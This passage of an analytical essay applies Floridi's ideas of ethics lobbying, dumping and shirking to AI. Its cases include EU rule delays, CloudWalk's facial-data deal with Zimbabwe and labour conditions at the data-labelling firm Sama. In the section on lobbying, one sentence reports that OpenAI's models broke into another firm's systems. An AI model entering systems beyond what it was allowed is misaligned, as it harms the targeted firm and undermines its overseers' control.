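The stated reason for the postponement, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties took effect. Companies may well have lobbied for more time, but that was ethics lobbying only if they argued that their own codes made the duties less urgent. Either way, the effect on Floridi's forecast is the same, because for at least another year much of what a European company does about the risks of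 a hiring system will depend on its own policies and on older laws such as the GDPR.

### Ignorance or incentive

Lobbying is the hardest case for Floridi's Socratic hope that better information will reduce the malpractices. Suppose Verrin's managers know exactly what harm a leak of ten years of facial data would do. If most of that harm would fall on shoppers while most of the profit goes to Verrin, knowing this gives the managers no reason to welcome the biometric law, and may even help them work out how much a delay is worth.

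Floridi (2018) argues in *Soft Ethics*, a short companion to the article on hard and soft ethics, that going beyond the law helps a company find opportunities that the public will accept and avoid expensive mistakes, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data. Ethics costs money, but he writes that "those who spend more spend less". If so, a company that lobbies against good law has miscalculated, and information could correct the mistake. But he adds that the advantage exists only where there is public trust and clear responsibility. If nobody can trace a harm to the company that caused it, ethics may not save that company money.

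In 2021 Floridi wrote that companies appeared reluctant or unable to solve their ethical problems, and he blamed strategy at the top and behaviour too deeply rooted to change. He called the Cambridge Analytica scandal predictable and preventable. His diagnosis suggests that the problem was not ignorance, although "unable" leaves some room for misjudgement. Information does not cure reluctance, and he now proposed compulsion. Even his 2019 remedies for lobbying, law and exposure, did not depend on teaching lobbyists anything.

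OpenAI's change of position between 2025 and 2026 can be read either way. On the Socratic reading, the company understood why the law should regulate development after its own models broke into another firm's systems. On the other reading, the incident changed OpenAI's interests, because the company now had to reassure regulators and had already paid for safeguards that its competitors had not. A clearer test would be whether a company accepts a law that costs it more than it costs its competitors, without a scandal pushing it to do so.

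Some critics of principle-based ethics think the Socratic picture is wrong to start with an individual who asks what to do. They start instead with a question from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss: who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? Persuading one company to behave better may achieve little if a competitor takes over the business it gives up. Verrin's managers could be convinced that the ten-year file is wrong and still fear losing the supermarkets to a rival that keeps such a file.

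In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) looks for this kind of pressure inside companies. "Ethics suppression" means that ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions, because reviewers can only advise, deadlines are short or responsibility is scattered. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and reports the pattern in all four. If that is right, a company can act badly even when some of its staff know better, because those staff don't make the decisions.

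The evidence is thin. Frimpong worked alone, coded public documents by hand, interviewed nobody, and acknowledges that the findings cannot establish what the organisations intended. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Frimpong chose companies that had both strong competition and documented ethical disputes or governance controversies, so finding the two together was almost guaranteed, and included no company under weak competition for comparison. Microsoft showed less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, yet Frimpong counts it as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk. The study describes a plausible mechanism, but it can't show that competition caused the disputes or controversies.

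Floridi said that the information should be for everyone, which includes legislators, and events in California fit that version of the claim better. SB 53 reflects the findings of an expert report that Governor Newsom called for after vetoing an earlier safety bill. He signed SB 53 seven weeks after OpenAI had offered him its alternative.

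## Moving harm elsewhere and doing less where it seems to pay less: dumping and shirking

A company that dislikes a law at home can lobby against it or do the work in a country where the law doesn't apply. Ethics dumping usually happens in the second way. Ethics shirking doesn't require moving work abroad, because a company can treat two groups of people differently in the same city.

### From medical research to face recognition

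According to Floridi, the European Commission coined the term "ethics dumping" in 2013. Its officials feared that, as research became more international, European organisations would run sensitive studies outside the EU in ways that Europe would not accept. One British researcher, for example, bypassed British law by experimenting on wild-caught primates in Kenya. Some researchers do this deliberately because their own country forbids the study, while others know too little about research ethics.

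The EU funded a project called TRUST to counter ethics dumping. The European Commission's *A global code of conduct to counter ethics dumping* describes the resulting Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, whose principles are fairness, respect, care and honesty. The project team consulted people whom researchers often study, including sex workers from a poor district of Nairobi and the San of southern Africa, whom outsiders had measured and photographed for more than a century with little benefit to them. The team presented the code to the European Parliament in June 2018, and the Commission made it a mandatory reference document for research it funds. The code therefore has some force over anyone who wants EU money, but much less over companies that pay for their own research, as many developers of digital technology do.

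Floridi applied the idea to digital technology and extended it to include importing the results. Verrin's training abroad is modeled on his hypothetical, in which the GDPR would forbid the training inside the EU, but the company can use the finished algorithms there without penalty or even disapproval. Floridi compares this to countries that ban growing genetically modified crops but allow people to import them.

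The company in this hypothetical may still be breaking EU law if a Paris office directs the training abroad, because Article 3 of the GDPR covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment wherever the processing takes place. The GDPR would normally not apply to a separate foreign firm at the training stage if it trains on the faces of people outside the EU.

Floridi also worries about organisations that import the results of unethical research without having exported the research themselves. The EU buys much of its AI from the United States and China, so a European police force could use a system whose development would have been unacceptable in Europe. Strictly, the police force would fall outside the definition of dumping, which requires both exporting and importing.

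### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

The best-known real case resembling the hypothetical is a deal that CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, signed with Zimbabwe's government in spring 2018. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* describes a framework agreement covering financial services and security at airports, railway stations and bus stations. CloudWalk would also help set up a national face database. MISA Zimbabwe (2018), a media-freedom organisation, had to rely on a report in the Chinese outlet *Global Times* for the details.

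CloudWalk wanted training data as well as a sale. Its research director, Yao Zhiqiang, told *Global Times* that black faces require considerably different technology from Asian ones because they differ in bone structure and features as well as colour. Gwagwa and Garbe report in *Exporting Repression?* that Beijing presented the deal as "win-win", since Chinese companies could train their algorithms on African faces and Zimbabwe would get advanced technology to monitor its population. Zimbabwe's government cited security as its reason for the deal.

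There is decent evidence that Zimbabwe agreed to send biometric data to CloudWalk, but the evidence for what followed is poor, and none of the accounts here gives the number of faces CloudWalk received. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, reports that the terms required Zimbabwe to send the data to CloudWalk's offices in China, and that it sent huge amounts. This rests on press reports and on ten Zimbabwean professionals whom Travers interviewed or surveyed in 2023, two of whom described the use of the data for training. Travers also cites research suggesting that the arrangement stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount. The headline of Biometric Update's 2022 article, *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, treats the transfer as done, but the text describes CloudWalk as still "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters.

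Travers calls the deal "algorithmic exploitation" and does not use Floridi's category. The deal resembles dumping because a company obtained, or at least sought, data from people who had little legal protection and whom nobody had consulted, to improve a product it could sell elsewhere. But the definition also requires that the practice would be unacceptable in the company's own country. Gwagwa and Garbe describe compulsory mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, so it's far from clear that China would have objected. Zimbabwe's government also wanted the cameras and willingly traded its citizens' facial data, while the Commission was thinking of researchers who take advantage of weak oversight.

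### Why the import is harder to stop

A public funder can refuse to pay for research that breaks its rules. Imports of facial recognition software built on such research are harder to catch, because the software doesn't show whose faces the developer used, and even a careful buyer depends on what the developer discloses. The people who were wronged live in another country and may never learn that their faces went into the product.

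European privacy regulators have dealt with part of this problem. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, gives guidance on what should happen when someone wants to use a model that its developer trained unlawfully on personal data.

| Situation | What the opinion advises |
|---|---|
| The developer uses the model itself, and the model still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case; the earlier breach is a factor if the developer relies on its "legitimate interest" in using the data |
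| Another company uses the model, and it still contains personal data | Regulators consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply if running the model involves no personal data, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

The leniency in the last row is limited. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it or obtaining that data through queries is insignificant, and regulators should not take the developer's word for this. They can also still act against the original training by fining the developer or, if lesser measures would not be enough and it is proportionate, ordering it to delete the whole model.

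The opinion's main limitation for dumping is the word "unlawful", which here means without a valid legal basis under the GDPR. If a foreign developer collected the faces legally under a weak local law, and the GDPR did not cover the collection, the opinion gives a regulator no grounds to object to the training. Floridi's proposed certification of where a product comes from could cover that case if the certifier applied an ethical standard as well as checking that the developer had obeyed local law.

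### Shirking and the word "mistakenly"

Floridi borrowed "shirking" from finance, where it means working less because one's return is smaller. For instance, an owner who sells most of a company's shares keeps less of the profit from an extra hour's work and may stop working that hour. Floridi credits Cowls and two co-authors with suggesting applying the word to ethics. There, the "work" is fulfilling duties, respecting rights and honouring commitments, and shirkers do less of it because they mistakenly think the return is smaller.

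The owner in the finance example is right that the return is smaller, so it is puzzling that Floridi's definition includes "mistakenly". Suppose Verrin correctly calculates that answering complaints in a poor market will never earn it anything, and leaves them unanswered. The definition, read literally, does not cover Verrin, even though Verrin does the same thing as a company that miscalculated, and its conduct is arguably worse.

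Floridi could answer that the return on ethical work includes more than profit, such as trust or the good of the people concerned. On that view, Verrin has underestimated the return. But if ethical work always has a high return in this wide sense, every shirker is mistaken by definition, and calling a shirker mistaken no longer distinguishes one case from another. Floridi could also say that shirking costs money later, through lawsuits or lost customers, but this is only sometimes true.

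Floridi's own account of the cause offers a better answer. He writes that people shirk where they mistakenly think their *responsibility* is lower. Verrin may be right about the money but still wrong about what it owes the person who complained. The definition would be easier to apply if Floridi had defined the mistake as one about responsibility, because an accuser would then have to show that the duty existed and that the company neglected it, without examining how much profit the company expected.

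### Who answers for the data worker?

In Floridi's account, people are tempted to shirk when their responsibility is distant, diminished, delegated or distributed. All four can apply at once. Suppose Verrin hires a contractor abroad to label its stored faces by age and sex. Verrin's managers never meet the labellers, their order fills only part of the labellers' week, they leave staffing to the contractor, and the contractor has several other clients. Verrin chooses the cheapest bid and sets a tight deadline. The contractor hires by the month so that it can cut staff quickly when the order ends. Each decision is ordinary in business, but together they lead a labeller to work unpaid on Saturdays for fear of losing the job.

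Floridi's remedy, from a 2016 article, starts from the harm and works back through the network of people and organisations that caused it. By default each of them is fully responsible, even if it didn't intend the harm, much as strict liability requires no proof of fault. Verrin therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the contractor, nor can the contractor by blaming Verrin's deadline. Adding another subcontractor doesn't reduce Verrin's responsibility either, because responsibility isn't divided into shares.

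The labeller also helped to cause the outcome, but Floridi allows exceptions to the default, and someone who had no real choice is an obvious candidate. The contractor will then argue that it had no choice either, since Verrin would have gone to a cheaper rival. Exceptions therefore have to depend on how much freedom each party had, and Verrin had the most because it set the price and the deadline.

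Real supply chains make even the first step difficult. Du and Okolo (2025) write in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* that some companies escape accountability because nobody has settled whether the client or the contractor is responsible for working conditions. Workers can also hardly hold the members of a network responsible if they don't know who is in it. Du and Okolo cite an investigation which found that Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier of data to large technology companies.

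### What researchers found at Sama

Sama labelled training data at centres in Kenya and Uganda and advertised an "ethical AI" supply chain that gave poor people work at a living wage. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three of its centres in April and May 2023 and drew on 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama had invited the researchers and arranged most of the interviews, but they also found workers independently.

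Sama estimated a living wage in Kenya at 27,469 shillings a month, about $201. One worker's payslip showed base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. A senior manager said that the living wage was a benchmark and that everyone reached it once bonuses were included. Managers also blamed inflation. They told the researchers that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed reported contracts of one or three months. Sama put people "on the bench" between projects, without pay, sometimes for months.

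Some evidence favoured Sama. In an earlier randomised trial, people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average over three years than those who did not. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms called Sama one of the better employers. After seeing the findings, Sama promised 24 changes, and Fairwork, the Oxford-based project behind the research, raised Sama's score from zero to five out of ten.

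Fairwork (2025) checked whether Sama had kept its promises and gave it three out of ten. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24. Workers earned more than the legal minimum and were paid on time, but Sama's living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants, and even employees with several years' service had no permanent contracts. Sama made or promised another 22 changes during the assessment, including higher pay floors and payment for compulsory meetings.

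The drop from five to three exaggerates any decline, because Fairwork had accepted some promises as evidence in 2023 and now wanted to see results. The sample also differed. Sama refused access to its sites, so Fairwork recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. This method was likely to attract people with complaints, and Fairwork does not present the workers as representative.

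Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep Meta's work. Seven months later, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down. Former content moderators had sued both Sama and Meta over work that Sama gave up in 2023. If their allegations are true, Sama may well have underestimated the return on treating them better, which would fit the word "mistakenly" in Floridi's definition of shirking. The word fits Meta less easily, since Meta could end the contract and carry on.

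### Harm in numbers, and what they leave out

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour-rights organisation Equidem, looks beyond a single contractor. It draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes trauma, substance dependency and retaliation against union members. Du and Okolo give a smaller figure for Equidem's 2025 survey, 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 separate incidents of psychological harm. One worker may have reported several incidents, so the number of workers harmed may differ.

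According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

These interviews are good evidence that some people suffered, but showing that a client is shirking would also require evidence that it looks after similar workers better somewhere else. Neither Equidem's figures nor the Sama studies provide that evidence.

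Language allows a more direct comparison, since one company serves users in many languages. Du and Okolo cite a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company's algorithms wrongly treated non-violent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. They also report that Facebook had only a few moderators for Afghanistan and removed less than 1% of hate speech there. Both findings concern social media moderation and predate today's AI models, so they can't show how large the gap in safety is now. Part of any gap is technical, because developers have less training text in some languages, but hiring only a few moderators is a choice and looks more like shirking.

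### Where the two overlap

In EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice*, the policy researcher Jun-E Tan applies Floridi's terms to Southeast Asia. Tan describes the treatment of Filipino content moderators who work for Facebook and YouTube through contractors as ethics shirking, but adds that the same happens in the United States and India. This weakens the argument that the companies do less because the workers are in the Philippines, and working for a contractor may matter more than the country. Tan found no obvious case of dumping in the region, but thought that Floridi's face-recognition example could happen in Malaysia, where data protection was weak.

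Content moderation is a poor fit for dumping because it isn't research and produces no result for the company to bring home. Data labelling can be both dumping and shirking. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which found that contracted workers in Nairobi labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses to help train its models. The benefit of that work goes back to wherever Meta sells the glasses. Whether it was dumping depends on the working conditions. Unpaid overtime would be unacceptable in Meta's home country too, but a wage that is low by American standards and comfortable in Nairobi might not be. If Meta also took less care because the workers worked for a contractor, it was shirking. Sama may also have been bluewashing, since it advertised a living wage but some workers' base pay fell short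 of it.

Floridi's examples show that dumping and shirking are not confined to poor countries. He suggests that gig work in rich countries may be a case of shirking. A delivery platform, for example, might give sick pay to its office staff but not to its riders, on the grounds that the riders are self-employed.

Floridi's example of dumping in a rich country is less convincing. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be in control of their vehicles at all times, but the United States is not a party to it, and several states have passed laws for automated vehicles. He gives this as a reason why most research on self-driving cars, and most of the resulting injuries, happened in the United States. A European carmaker would fit his definition if it tested a system in Arizona that it was not allowed to test at home and then sold the finished system in Europe, but an American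 company testing in Arizona would not, because it has not exported anything.
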